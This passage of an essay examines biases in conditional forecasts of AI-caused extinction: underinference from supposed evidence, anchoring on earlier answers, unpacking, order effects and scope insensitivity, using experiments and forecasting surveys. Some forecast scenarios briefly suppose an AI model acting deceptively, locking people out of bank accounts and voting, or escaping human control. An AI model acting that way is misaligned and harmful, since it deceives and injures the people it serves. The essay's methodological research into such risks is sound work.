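| Average time per task (seconds) | 27 | 31 | 46 |

The error is the absolute difference between a person's answer and the correct one. Supposing one colour increased the error by 4.0 points, or more than half, and supposing both increased it by 2.4 points.

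Responsiveness measures direction. When the two bags are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule makes the odds of bag A equal to the likelihood ratio of the ball. Aina and colleagues estimated the power α that best fits what people actually answered:

odds of A given the ball = (likelihood ratio)^α

An α below 1 means that people treat the evidence as weaker than it is, which is called underinference. Suppose that two bags are equally likely at first, and that 85% of the balls in bag A and 15% of those in bag B are blue. A blue ball has a likelihood ratio of 85/15, or about 5.7, so the correct probability of bag A is 85%. An α of 0.76 would give 79%, and an α of 0.63 would give 75%. People underinferred even from a ball they could see, and they underinferred more when they only supposed one. For the group that supposed both colours, the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 could be due to chance.

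The contradictory pairs come from people who put the probability of bag A above 50% whether the ball was blue or orange, or below 50% in both cases. The total-probability identity rules this out, just as it rules out P(U|c) and P(U|not-c) both being above P(U).

Before collecting the data, Aina and colleagues asked economists who knew the field to predict how the group that supposed both colours would compare with the group that saw the ball. Of the 38 who replied, 14 expected supposing both colours to make people more accurate, 23 expected no difference, and one correctly expected it to make them less accurate. The designer of a forecasting survey could easily fail to expect this loss of accuracy too.

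Supposing one colour increased the error across most of the distribution, so a few careless participants did not produce these results. People who supposed one colour also did not improve with practice, and their errors grew by about 0.4 points a round. But on the 70–30 mixture, the closest to the one researchers normally use, neither way of supposing made a detectable difference.

Hypothetical evidence also made answers noisier. The experiment repeated some problems with the bags swapped, and people who supposed a colour disagreed with their own earlier answer by about 7 points more than people who saw the ball. This kind of noise mostly averages out in a large survey, but underinference doesn't, because everyone errs in the same direction.

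### Why comparing both outcomes helped only sometimes

The average for the group that supposed both colours combines quite different results for symmetric and asymmetric problems. In four of the ten problems the mixtures were symmetric, as with 85% blue in one bag and 15% in the other, so a blue ball was exactly as strong evidence for bag A as an orange ball was for bag B. Supposing one colour added 4.5 points to the error in these problems, while contrast reasoning removed the harm for people who supposed both, whose error rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Contrast reasoning did not help in the six asymmetric problems, where the error rose by between 3 and 4 points whether people supposed one colour or both.

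One of the asymmetric problems had 30% blue balls in bag A and 95% in bag B. An orange ball is strong evidence for bag A, with a likelihood ratio of 70/5, or 14, and a correct answer of 93%. A blue ball is much weaker evidence for bag B, with a likelihood ratio of 95/30, or about 3.2, and a correct answer of 76%. Someone who works out the 93% and assumes that a blue ball is equally informative will overestimate the probability of bag B by 17 points.

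In 14% of the pairs of answers to asymmetric problems, the two answers mirrored each other to within a point. These pairs accounted for all of the growth in error as the problems became more asymmetric. Seeing both outcomes together therefore seems to help people when they can use one answer to check the other, but to mislead some of them when they can't.

Extending this to catastrophe questions is an inference, since Aina and colleagues tested only bags, but the questions are nearly always asymmetric. In the running example, c multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 20, whereas its absence divides them by only about 2.9. By the measure of asymmetry that Aina and colleagues use, which is the difference between the two strengths divided by their sum, this scores 0.74, against 0.63 for the bags with 30% and 95% blue balls. A warning is usually rare and strong, and its absence common and weak.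 (The exception is a warning that precedes almost every catastrophe, because its absence would then be very reassuring.)

A forecaster who assumed the evidence in the running example was symmetric would divide the odds by 20 if c did not happen, and put P(U|not-c) at 0.05% instead of 0.34%. Combined with their other answers, that implies a P(U) of 0.72%, not the 1% they started with. A survey that shows both branches on one screen, as some formats discussed later do, therefore gives people the information they need to notice the contradiction, but it may not correct underinference.

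### The size of the effect in the running example

To see how much underinference could matter, we can apply the coefficients from the bag experiments to the forecaster who starts at 1% and has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. This is only an illustration, because the bags were equally likely at the start and people make further mistakes when one possibility is much rarer than the other.

| How the forecaster meets c | α | P(U given c) | Uncertainty about U that learning c would remove |
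|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1 | 16.8% | 29% |
| c observed | 0.76 | 9.0% | 10% |
| c supposed, alongside not-c | 0.70 | 7.6% | 7% |
| c supposed alone | 0.63 | 6.2% | 5% |

The last column shows the value of information from the first section, as a share of its maximum, with P(U) and P(c) held at 1% and 4%. It falls much faster than the conditional probability. Going from observing c to supposing c alone lowers the conditional probability from 9% to about 6% and cuts the value of information by about half.

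Aina and colleagues found that supposing evidence, rather than observing it, reduced accuracy more when the evidence was stronger. A ranking of warning signs might survive if everyone underinferred equally from every event, but this pattern would lead forecasters to undervalue the best signs most. Aina and colleagues suggest that a similar process explains earlier experiments in which people undervalued informative sources when deciding whether to acquire information, because people have to imagine what a source might reveal before choosing it.

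### Whether the results carry over to forecasters

Participants in the bag experiment knew the exact mixtures, so they only had to combine the numbers they were given. Someone forecasting extinction after a hypothetical AI incident must also estimate the likelihood ratio, by imagining how often such incidents would happen in worlds that are heading for disaster and in worlds that are not. That could make hypothetical thinking harder. But Aina and colleagues think their abstract setting may itself have made the possibilities difficult to imagine. They suggest people might do better with more familiar and concrete events, and an AI incident is at least concrete.

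Expertise might help too, although the experiment gives only weak reasons to expect it. Participants who did well on a short test of overriding a tempting wrong answer were about 4 points more accurate than those who did badly when they saw the ball. Their accuracy still fell by about 3 points when they had to suppose the ball was a particular colour, compared with 5.5 points for those who did badly, and the difference between those two drops could be chance. Superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities than these participants, but mostly in updating on real news rather than on hypothetical events.

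Weak incentives are a less convincing explanation. In the group that supposed one colour, a participant's guess affected the £2 bonus lottery only if the ball turned out to be that colour. Otherwise, the participant received a flat £1. This might have encouraged careless answers, but these participants took slightly longer than those who saw the ball and reported finding the tasks harder.

By contrast, an experiment on people's beliefs about their own intelligence found a bias in responses to observed evidence that was absent from hypothetical judgments. In *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, Kozakiewicz (2024) gave participants an IQ test and asked how likely they were to be in each tenth of the distribution, from rank 1 (the best) to rank 10. A computer then drew a ball from one of two boxes. One box held balls numbered 1 to 10, and every ball in the other carried the participant's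 true rank. Some participants saw the number drawn and judged which box it came from, while others made that judgment hypothetically for each of the ten possible numbers. Both groups gave the same weight to the answer Bayes' rule prescribed. However, participants who saw a 1, 2 or 3 thought it was about 10 percentage points more likely to be their true rank than did participants who saw a worse number. The hypothetical judgments did not favor flattering numbers in this way.

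This is real counter-evidence, though the design made a gap between the groups less likely. To keep them comparable, Kozakiewicz had the people who would see a number consider every possible number beforehand, so they had done the hypothetical exercise too. The supposers also judged all ten numbers, which gave them plenty to compare. Still, the observed answer isn't always better. Real news brings emotions that supposed news doesn't. After an actual AI disaster, frightened forecasters might overshoot, and the number they gave calmly some years earlier could be closer to the truth.

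The word "suppose" is also ambiguous. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson distinguish suppositions in the indicative mood (if this *is* so) from those in the subjunctive (if this *were* so). If the ball in the computer's hidden draw is blue, you learn something about the bag, but you would learn nothing about it if someone were to paint the ball blue. P(U|c) requires the indicative reading, which treats c as a discovery about the kind of world we live in.

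Some of the students in the election experiment may have treated the supposed win as a local accident rather than as evidence about the wider race. If Clinton had won one more swing state by such an accident, his chances elsewhere would have been much the same. The results are consistent with this reading, since students who supposed the win gave an average of 53%, close to the 51% from those who supposed nothing. A respondent to an AI survey might likewise imagine someone inserting the incident into the world as they now picture it. They would then count the incident's effects but leave out what it revealed about how well people control their AI systems. Their answer would be too low mainly because of how they read the question, not because they failed to imagine the incident, and clearer wording might fix it.

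### Learning c together with other news

Asking forecasters for P(U) again after c happens is an imperfect check on their earlier conditional answers, because nobody ever learns only c. Anyone who hears that AI has locked people out of their bank accounts will also hear which system did it, how long it lasted and what the government did next.

P(U|c) is an average over all the forms that c could take. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if the incident happens, there is an 80% chance that the authorities will contain it easily, leaving a 6% probability of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that they will struggle, leaving a 60% probability. The average is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 60% = 16.8%. If the incident then happens and the authorities contain it easily, the forecaster should say 6%. These answers are consistent, although a researcher might take the drop of nearly two-thirds as a sign of bias. The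 two figures need to agree only on average, over many forecasters and many events.

People also often remain unsure whether c has happened. The lab involved may deny that its model acted deceptively, or experts may disagree about the cost of the damage. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues point to a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, under which the forecaster averages the two conditional probabilities, weighted by their new confidence in c. If the forecaster in the running example becomes 70% sure that c happened, their new P(U) should be 0.7 × 16.8% + 0.3 × 0.34%, or about 11.9%. Here too, the difference between the new P(U) and P(U|c) is not an error.

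The laboratory experiments avoid most of this problem because participants learn only the colour of a ball. They are therefore better evidence about the effect of supposing an event than any follow-up of a few forecasters after a single incident.

### Experts who had committed themselves in advance

When evidence contradicts a view that experts have defended, they may update less than they had said they would. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts and going back to them afterwards. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same title, reports that hedgehogs moved 19% as far as Bayes' theorem required when events went against their forecasts and 80% as far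 when events went their way. For foxes, the figures were 59% and 60%.

Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) considers whether the excuses experts made for failed forecasts were rational. Some experts said, for example, that they had been right about everything except the timing, or that an improbable shock had intervened. Such excuses can be reasonable, since other new information arrives alongside real events. In *Roots of Disagreement*, both the sceptics and the worried participants had positions to defend, so they might well make similar excuses.

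Seeing the ball probably helped in the bag experiment because nobody there cared whether it came from bag A. For AI, the experiments suggest that P(U|c) may be too low if the aim is to find warning signs. The same answers may be too optimistic for predicting whether experts will agree by 2030. A sceptic who updated like Tetlock's foxes after being wrong would go from 1% to about 10% on learning c, not to the 16.8% they had predicted, and one who updated like the hedgehogs would reach only 4%.

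Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets" on the issues that divide them, with scorecards that give them a reason to honour the bets. Conditional forecasts could serve as the terms of these bets, provided that someone asks the forecasters after the deadline what they now believe.

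### When imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Tetlock also found that imagining a scenario can make it seem more likely. In a part of the book that LeCompte summarises, experts worked through scenarios of how the future might unfold, an exercise many organisations use to make people more open-minded. The exercise raised their probabilities more when the scenario involved change and when they had more detail. Their probabilities for competing scenarios could add up to well over 100%. There was limited evidence that the exercise also made their forecasts less accurate.

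Experts were more susceptible than people from outside the field, and foxes more than hedgehogs. This is a problem for extinction surveys, which recruit experts and open-minded generalists. When Tetlock confronted the experts with the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, whereas foxes moved towards the ones they had developed during it. Hedgehogs and foxes may therefore correct their answers quite differently when survey software asks for a revision.

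The forecasts about a Soviet invasion of Poland in the previous section fit this pattern. The bag experiment could not have produced the effect, because a blue ball doesn't suggest any story about bag A. Forecasters asked about an AI incident immediately think of a story, and if that story inflates P(U|c) after they have already given P(U), the relative risk will be too high.

Both errors may well occur in the same survey. Most of the superforecasters' relative risks in *Conditional Trees* were close to 1. That would fit underinferring, but it would also fit anchoring on their first answer or a sincere view that the events had little bearing on extinction. Any first answers above the ceiling seem more likely to come from a persuasive story.

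Researchers therefore shouldn't correct conditional answers with a multiplier from the laboratory. If they took the running example's 16.8% to be an underestimate, they might scale up its odds by the difference between people who supposed one colour (0.63) and people who saw it (0.76). The result would be 27%, which is above this forecaster's ceiling of 25%, so the correction would make a coherent forecast incoherent.

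## Anchoring on the unconditional figure and the order of questions

Anchoring is the influence of a number someone has already seen or stated on their later estimates. A forecaster who has just typed 1% for P(U) may give a low P(U|c) because they still have the 1% in mind, whatever they think of c. This would explain why so many relative risks in *Conditional Trees* were close to 1. Other explanations fit equally well, and they are hard to distinguish when a survey always asks for P(U) first.

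### Experiments on anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

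People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. In another experiment in the same paper, two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 2,250 when the list on the blackboard began with 8 and 512 when it began with 1. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but by far too little. This experiment is closer to a forecasting survey than the wheel experiment is, because forecasters produce P(U) themselves.

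Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, tested 55 trainee doctors, most of whom had studied Bayesian reasoning. The doctors read short referral letters and rated the probability of a particular disease. Before reading a letter about a possible overactive thyroid, some rated their agreement with the statement that over 95% of young women with substantial weight loss have the condition. Others saw the same statement with a figure below 0.000001%. Across this letter and another like it, the high anchor doubled the odds the doctors gave the disease (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.81 times). Doubling the odds turns a 10% estimate into about 18%. The doctors had only 90 seconds per letter, which may have encouraged shortcuts, although the screening round of *Conditional Trees* allowed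 even less time.

Unlike these anchors, P(U) is relevant to the forecast. Bayes' rule starts from P(U), and a forecaster who thinks c is weak evidence ought to stay close to it. A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on an estimate is a mistake. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines anchoring bias as setting the revised probability "inappropriately close" to a starting value, but nobody knows how close is appropriate for a conditional forecast about extinction.

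### Why estimates stay near the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to people adjusting too little from their starting value. In a later version of this explanation, people adjust in steps and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Almost any small probability of human extinction seems plausible, so someone starting at 1% might well stop at 2%.

If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, hurrying them should make it worse. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after learning that each was longer or shorter than a given figure, which was half or double the true length. Their estimates were about 1,570 km longer with the high figures than with the low ones, although the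 two sets of rivers were equally long on average. The effect was not significantly larger for people who had only two minutes for the whole list, but this is not a very strong test, because those people didn't report feeling more hurried than the others. Röseler and colleagues still think that some model of adjustment is the most promising explanation. But their results give a reason to doubt that 20 minutes per question protects forecasters from anchoring.

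Another theory is that thinking about the anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it. A forecaster who has just settled on 1% has been thinking of reasons why extinction is unlikely, and still has them in mind when c comes up. Röseler and colleagues consider the main version of this theory falsified. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) propose a related process that affects interpretation rather than memory. People form a tentative leaning early and then distort new information to fit it.

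People may also want to look consistent, to others or to themselves. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) asked participants to write down an initial estimate before receiving more information. This made their final beliefs substantially less accurate, which Falk and Zimmermann attribute to an internal desire to act consistently. Falk and Zimmermann (2011) had earlier found in experiments that people value consistency in others and expect others to value it in them. This could matter a good deal for experts who have publicly stated their probability of extinction.

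Hiding the forecaster's earlier answer for P(U) should help if the trouble comes from looking at the number. If it comes from having committed to the number, hiding it won't help, and survey designers would have to ask for P(U) after the conditional forecasts or get the two kinds of forecast from different people.

### P(U) in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

The interviews for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin and colleagues) could easily have caused anchoring. In the script, which is in the paper's appendix, the interviewer asks for P(U) near the start and writes it on a diagram that the interviewee can see. If the interviewee hesitates, the interviewer can explain that a rough figure will do and that nobody will hold them to it. After the interviewee has chosen an event, the interviewer repeats the figure, starting with the words "Remember that your current probability", and asks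 for an updated one. This wording prompts the interviewee to adjust the earlier number rather than make a fresh judgement about a world in which c has happened.

The interviewees' conditional answers averaged 1.89 times their starting probability, and the middle half were between 1.3 and 2 times. These multiples look small for events that people had picked because they would raise the estimate a lot. But 13 of the 21 experts started above 10%, and someone who starts at 50% can at most double it.

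In the main survey, respondents gave P(U) before they saw any of the conditions. The superforecasters also predicted the experts' P(U), so they had a second, probably much higher number in mind. According to a footnote, respondents could not revise "this forecast" later in the survey, which apparently refers to their initial P(U). The superforecasters had also spent weeks debating AI risk with people who disagreed with them, so they were already very familiar with their own P(U).

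In the follow-up survey on combinations of events, each superforecaster received a personal spreadsheet that listed their earlier P(U), P(c) and P(U|c) above the empty cells for the sixteen combinations. The spreadsheet also calculated the P(U) that their new answers implied. Five of the seven kept their earlier P(U). Thirty-two new numbers are unlikely to average out to an old one by accident, so these five had probably either worked from the old figure or adjusted their answers until the two agreed. They may have done so because they were anchored or because they still believed the old figure. The other two raised their P(U) about fourfold despite seeing the old number.

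### What an unchanged answer could mean

On the question about AI locking people out of money, voting and other services, three of the eight superforecasters gave a P(U|c) equal to their P(U). They may have anchored on P(U), thought about the event and concluded that it had no bearing on extinction, or repeated the number because they were in a hurry. When an answer moves only slightly, underinference from imagined evidence is another possible explanation.

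Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to surveys that differ only in how they handle P(U).

| How the survey asks for P(U) | What it adds |
|---|---|
| First, and it stays in view | The usual design, for comparison |
| First, and then it disappears | Shows whether seeing the number matters once people have committed to it |
| Last | Shows whether stating the number first matters |
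| Only from a separate group | Keeps the conditional answers from influencing P(U) |

If forecasters sincerely think that c is irrelevant, their average P(U|c) should be about the same in every version. If they anchor on P(U), their average P(U|c) for an alarming event should be higher when they haven't yet stated P(U). The comparison has to use the level of P(U|c), not its distance from the same person's P(U), because someone who answers the conditional question first may anchor on that answer and give a P(U) that is too high, which also brings the two numbers close together.

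A careless respondent can copy one number down the page whatever the order of the questions, so detecting haste requires a different test. The survey could include a condition that nobody could sensibly ignore, such as AI having killed nine-tenths of humanity by 2090. A respondent who has a low P(U) and gives that same figure under this condition almost certainly did not read the condition.

Hiding P(U) could also introduce the opposite error, in which forecasters give their initial estimate too little weight. In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people judged the probability that a man was an engineer rather than a lawyer after learning that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or the reverse. When his description had no bearing on his profession, they answered 50% in both cases, ignoring the makeup of the group. A forecaster who no longer has an initial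 estimate of 1% in mind might likewise judge an AI incident by how alarming it sounds. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* makes a related point about medicine, that giving clinicians a well-founded base rate as a reference point can be constructive. So if P(U|c) is higher when P(U) is hidden, forecasters may have escaped an anchor or forgotten how unlikely they thought extinction was.

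McCaslin and colleagues did not run this comparison, and the anchoring experiments above did not involve conditional forecasts of catastrophe. None of these studies directly tests whether forecasters anchor P(U|c) on P(U) when the subject is human extinction.

The comparison would also need far more people than *Conditional Trees* had. Individual estimates of P(U) range from a small fraction of a percent to tens of percent, so differences between people would easily hide a moderate difference between versions. The surveys of AI researchers described in AI Impacts' *FAQ* would be more suitable. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and already gave different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups, because earlier answers had depended on the framing. Only about 10% of the respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. That would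 help, because it is hard to hide P(U) from people who have been stating their own estimate of it for years.

### How much it matters to ask the same person twice

Political scientists have measured something similar on a large scale. When they test whether a piece of information changes people's opinions, they can ask for the opinion only afterwards, or both before and afterwards. Researchers traditionally worried that people asked twice would stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found little to no such bias across six studies (*Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*).

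*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) then reported a much larger test, which repeated six experiments with three different samples, totaling 13,163 American adults. One experiment measured how much support for foreign aid rose when respondents learned that it is only about 1% of the federal budget. Asking for people's opinions beforehand made the measured effects slightly but consistently smaller. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, even when the two questions have to appear close together, because the results are much more precise. They cite an estimate that a small effect that takes about 1,000 respondents to detect when each answers once takes only 200 to 600 when each answers twice.

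This is the best evidence that anchoring on one's own earlier answer may be modest. It also supports asking each forecaster for both P(U) and P(U|c), which researchers need to do anyway to check coherence. But these respondents received real information and gave opinions on policy, where few people have an exact figure to defend. In a conditional survey, forecasters give a second probability for the same event, sometimes with the first still on the page, which could easily produce more anchoring than a question about foreign aid.

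### When P(U) changes during the survey

Specific questions about AI disasters can make extinction seem likelier, even to someone who doesn't expect any of those disasters. Psychologists call it unpacking when a description breaks an event into the particular ways it could come about. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed in the 1990s, explains why unpacking tends to raise the judged probability. It treats a probability judgement as a comparison between the support, or strength of evidence, that comes to mind for two competing descriptions:

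judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for description A. Suppose "AI causes human extinction" has a support of 1 and its alternative has 99, which gives a probability of 1%. If listing routes to extinction, such as engineered pathogens and seized weapons, raises the support to 2.5, the probability becomes 2.5/101.5, or about 2.5%. The event is the same, but the list brings to mind possibilities that the general description did not.

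Anchoring may make the first P(U) too low for a similar reason. Tversky and Kahneman report that most people preferred a bet with a 50% chance of winning to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. The second bet wins 52% of the time, but people seem to start from the 10% and adjust too little. Forecasters may likewise start from the probability of a single route to catastrophe and adjust too little for the others.

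AI Impacts' 2023 survey may show an effect of unpacking. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10% that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause it. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts did not design this as a test of unpacking, though, and people's preference for round numbers may exaggerate the gap. Details can raise probability estimates even when they provide no real evidence. Phang and colleagues also gave some doctors letters with extra symptoms that were typical of a disease but too common to help diagnose it, and the doctors' odds for the disease nearly tripled.

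For a conditional survey, this means that the recorded P(U) may be out of date. Suppose a forecaster starts with a P(U) of 1%, reads several conditions, and would now say 2%. The next event has a 40% chance of happening, and the forecaster thinks it has nothing to do with extinction. They sincerely answer 2%, and the survey records a relative risk of 2. The total-probability identity then gives a P(U|not-c) of 0.33%, wrongly implying that the forecaster would think extinction less likely if the event didn't happen. On McCaslin and colleagues' measure, learning whether it happens would remove about 6% of the forecaster's uncertainty. Among the superforecasters, only one of the fifteen questions scored higher.

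If the next event does matter and the forecaster answers 4%, the survey software flags an inconsistency, because 40% of 4% is 1.6%, which is more than the original 1%. The sensible fix is to raise P(U), since 4% is coherent with a P(U) of 2%. A forecaster who can't revise P(U) has to lower one of the other two answers, even though both were sincere.

Anchoring makes the relative risk too low, while an outdated P(U) makes it too high. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. As a simple precaution, researchers can ask for P(U) again at the end. If the answer has changed, they know that the first figure is a poor denominator for the relative risk.

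### Earlier conditions and the direction of time

Between conditional questions, respondents have to stop supposing one event and start supposing another. Someone who has spent 20 minutes imagining a world where AI has locked people out of their bank accounts may still partly assume it when the next question is about revenue from deep learning. Or the contrast could make revenue growth seem trivial. Respondents may also anchor on their last conditional answer instead of on P(U).

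The main survey in *Conditional Trees* randomized the order of questions within each of two blocks, but the 2030 block always came before the 2050 to 2070 block. Any difference between the answers about near and distant events could therefore be partly due to the fixed order of the blocks.

The interviews also went in chronological order, from an event by about 2030 to one by 2050 and another by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues note that they could have started with the latest date and worked backwards. They suspect the answers would have been quite different, but don't know whether they would have been better, and suggest testing this.

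The laws of probability allow either direction, but each seems likely to cause its own mistakes. An interviewee who works forwards builds a chain of events, and people tend to overestimate the probability of a whole chain. In the marble experiment, most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which wins 48% of the time, to a simple 50% bet. An interviewee who works backwards starts close to the catastrophe and asks what would have come before it. This is a good way to find possible warning signs, but it encourages people to think about P(c|U), which can be several times larger than P(U|c).

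### Randomising the order

Survey designers often respond to order effects by randomizing the question order for each respondent. This lets them measure the effect and keeps any one question from always having the favored position. It doesn't remove the effect from anyone's answers, since each person still sees the questions in some order.

The average can also be wrong for P(U) and P(U|c). In the invented figures below, an unanchored forecaster would answer 1% for P(U) and 16.8% for P(U|c). Whichever question is asked first, the second answer is too close to the first.

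| | P(U) | P(U given c) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | 1% | 16.8% | 16.8 |
| P(U) asked first | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| P(U) asked last | 3% | 16.8% | 5.6 |
| Average answers across both orders | 2% | 13.4% | 6.7 |

Asking the questions in either order brings the two answers closer together, so averaging across the orders can't recover the true gap. A researcher could recover it by using only the first answer from each group, here 1% and 16.8%. But each forecaster then supplies only one usable number, so the researcher can't check whether any individual's answers are coherent or see which forecasters would change their estimates if the event happened.

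Randomising the order of the conditions is less effective with only eight superforecasters. The seven questions in the 2030 block can appear in 5,040 orders, and the group saw at most eight of them. One person's answer dominated the average for the question about AI locking people out of services. If that answer depended on which questions this person had already seen, randomising the order for the other seven did nothing to correct it.

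## Insensitivity to the size of the event and to very small probabilities

A forecaster may give the same probability of extinction whether an AI accident kills 1,000 people or 1,000,000, and randomising the questions does not fix this. Economists call it scope insensitivity, which means giving nearly the same answer when the size, number or time span in a question changes greatly. The classic evidence comes from surveys about money, where the pattern is easier to call a mistake than in forecasts.

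### Birds and oil spills

After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon hired economists to study whether surveys could reliably put a price on damage to nature. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people how much they would pay to protect migratory waterfowl. Different versions of the questionnaire mentioned 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 bird deaths, but the amounts did not rise with the number of birds. Other people valued programmes to reduce the harm from oil spills. Those who considered only spills under 50,000 gallons named larger sums than those who considered spills of all sizes.

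Exxon stood to gain from evidence that such surveys were unreliable, though one of the economists later wrote that the company had no influence on the studies. The studies' conclusion also rests on the assumption that losing 200,000 birds is worse than losing 2,000, which few people would dispute.

Forecasting has no equally general assumption. At least three quantities in a conditional catastrophe question can increase: the size of c, the time allowed for U, and the severity of U. The laws of probability have different implications for an increase in each.

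| What changes | What coherence requires | What equal answers from one person imply |
|---|---|---|
| c becomes a larger accident | Nothing about which answer is higher | The size of the accident carries no information about U |
| U gets a later deadline | The answer can't fall | U has no chance of first happening in the added years |
| U becomes more severe | The answer can't rise | Any catastrophe that met the milder definition would also meet the severe one |

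### A larger accident within a smaller one

Let A be an AI accident that kills at least 1,000 people, and B one that kills at least 1,000,000. Every accident that counts as B also counts as A, so the futures with A divide into those with B and those without it. The total-probability identity, with A already supposed, becomes:

P(U|A) = P(B|A) × P(U|B) + P(not-B|A) × P(U|A without B)

P(U|A) is therefore a weighted average of the other two conditional probabilities and must lie between them. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 5% of such accidents would kill a million people, and puts the probability of extinction at 30% after an accident that large and 4% after a smaller one. P(U|A) is then 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.3%.

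If the forecaster instead thought that half of all such accidents would kill a million people, P(U|A) would be 17%. The answer for B would be less than twice the answer for A, although the forecaster still thinks U is 7.5 times as likely after the larger accident as after the smaller one. Researchers who want to measure the effect of size should therefore compare ranges that don't overlap, such as 1,000 to 999,999 deaths and 1,000,000 or more.

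If a forecaster answers 5% for both A and B, the identity makes P(U|A without B) 5% as well, provided that B is neither impossible nor certain given A. These answers are coherent, and they imply that someone who already knows that an AI accident has killed at least 1,000 people would learn nothing more about extinction from the death toll.

That belief is strange, but a forecaster could defend it. The toll might depend mostly on whether the faulty system ran one hospital or a national power grid, and so be weak evidence of how hard AI is to control. Two effects might also cancel out, because a larger accident may reveal a more dangerous technology but may also frighten governments into controlling it. In the mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, some respondents expected "warning events" to lead to protective rules before any AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

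If the second effect is stronger, the larger accident lowers the risk. A forecaster could put the probability of U at 2% given B and 5% given A without B, which makes P(U|A) 4.85%. One of the conditions in *Conditional Trees* rules out most of this effect by supposing both that AI kills over a million people and that the world responds ineffectively. The superforecasters' average relative risk for that condition was 23.2, but we can't infer from this what they would have said about the deaths alone.

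An average can also hide sensitivity to size. If half of the respondents move from 5% to 9% for the larger accident and the other half move from 5% to 1%, the average stays at 5%. A researcher who asked separate groups about the two accidents, as Desvousges and colleagues did with the birds, would see no difference in the averages and might wrongly conclude that nobody had noticed the death toll. Asking each person about both accidents, and for their reasons, avoids this mistake. But it also makes the contrast obvious, and some people may change their second answer only because the researcher seems to expect it.

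### Deadlines and severity

Experts do respond to deadlines when they forecast for several dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe with slow AI progress was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, it was 1%, 5% and 10%.

They respond to severity too. The median expert gave a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by the same date, the medians were only the 1% and 5% given above. It is much harder to judge whether these experts lowered their estimates enough, because a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50, and no law of probability determines how fast estimates should fall as the death toll rises.

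AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers is less clear evidence of how a deadline affects answers, because different people answered each version. The 1,321 researchers who gave a probability that future AI advances would *ever* cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). A separate group of 655 gave a probability for the same outcome within the next 100 years, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

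Equal medians could mean that people ignored the deadline. They could also mean that people expect the danger to come in the first century of advanced AI or not at all, which is a reasonable view. The means differ in the right direction, but the gap is so small that it may well be due to chance.

The deadline for c raises the same issue as the size of c. Any accident by 2030 is also an accident by 2050, so P(U|c) for the later deadline is a weighted average over early and late accidents. An early accident leaves more time for a catastrophe before 2100 and may suggest that AI is advancing quickly, but it also leaves more time to respond. A forecaster could therefore give equal answers for the two deadlines after judging that these effects cancel out, or after overlooking the date.

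### A narrower catastrophe with a higher median

As noted in the previous section, the median probability in the AI Impacts survey was oddly lower for catastrophe from AI advances in general (5%) than for catastrophe from human inability to control AI (10%). This closely resembles the oil-spill result, in which people offered more to reduce the harm from small spills than from all spills.

AI Impacts' list of medians from earlier rounds shows the same oddity in 2022, when the median was 10% for the narrower wording and 5% for the broader one. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ of October 2025 described the results as "coming soon", and Kauk's paper of November 2026 still uses the 2023 round as its human benchmark. There are therefore no later results to show whether the gap has lasted.

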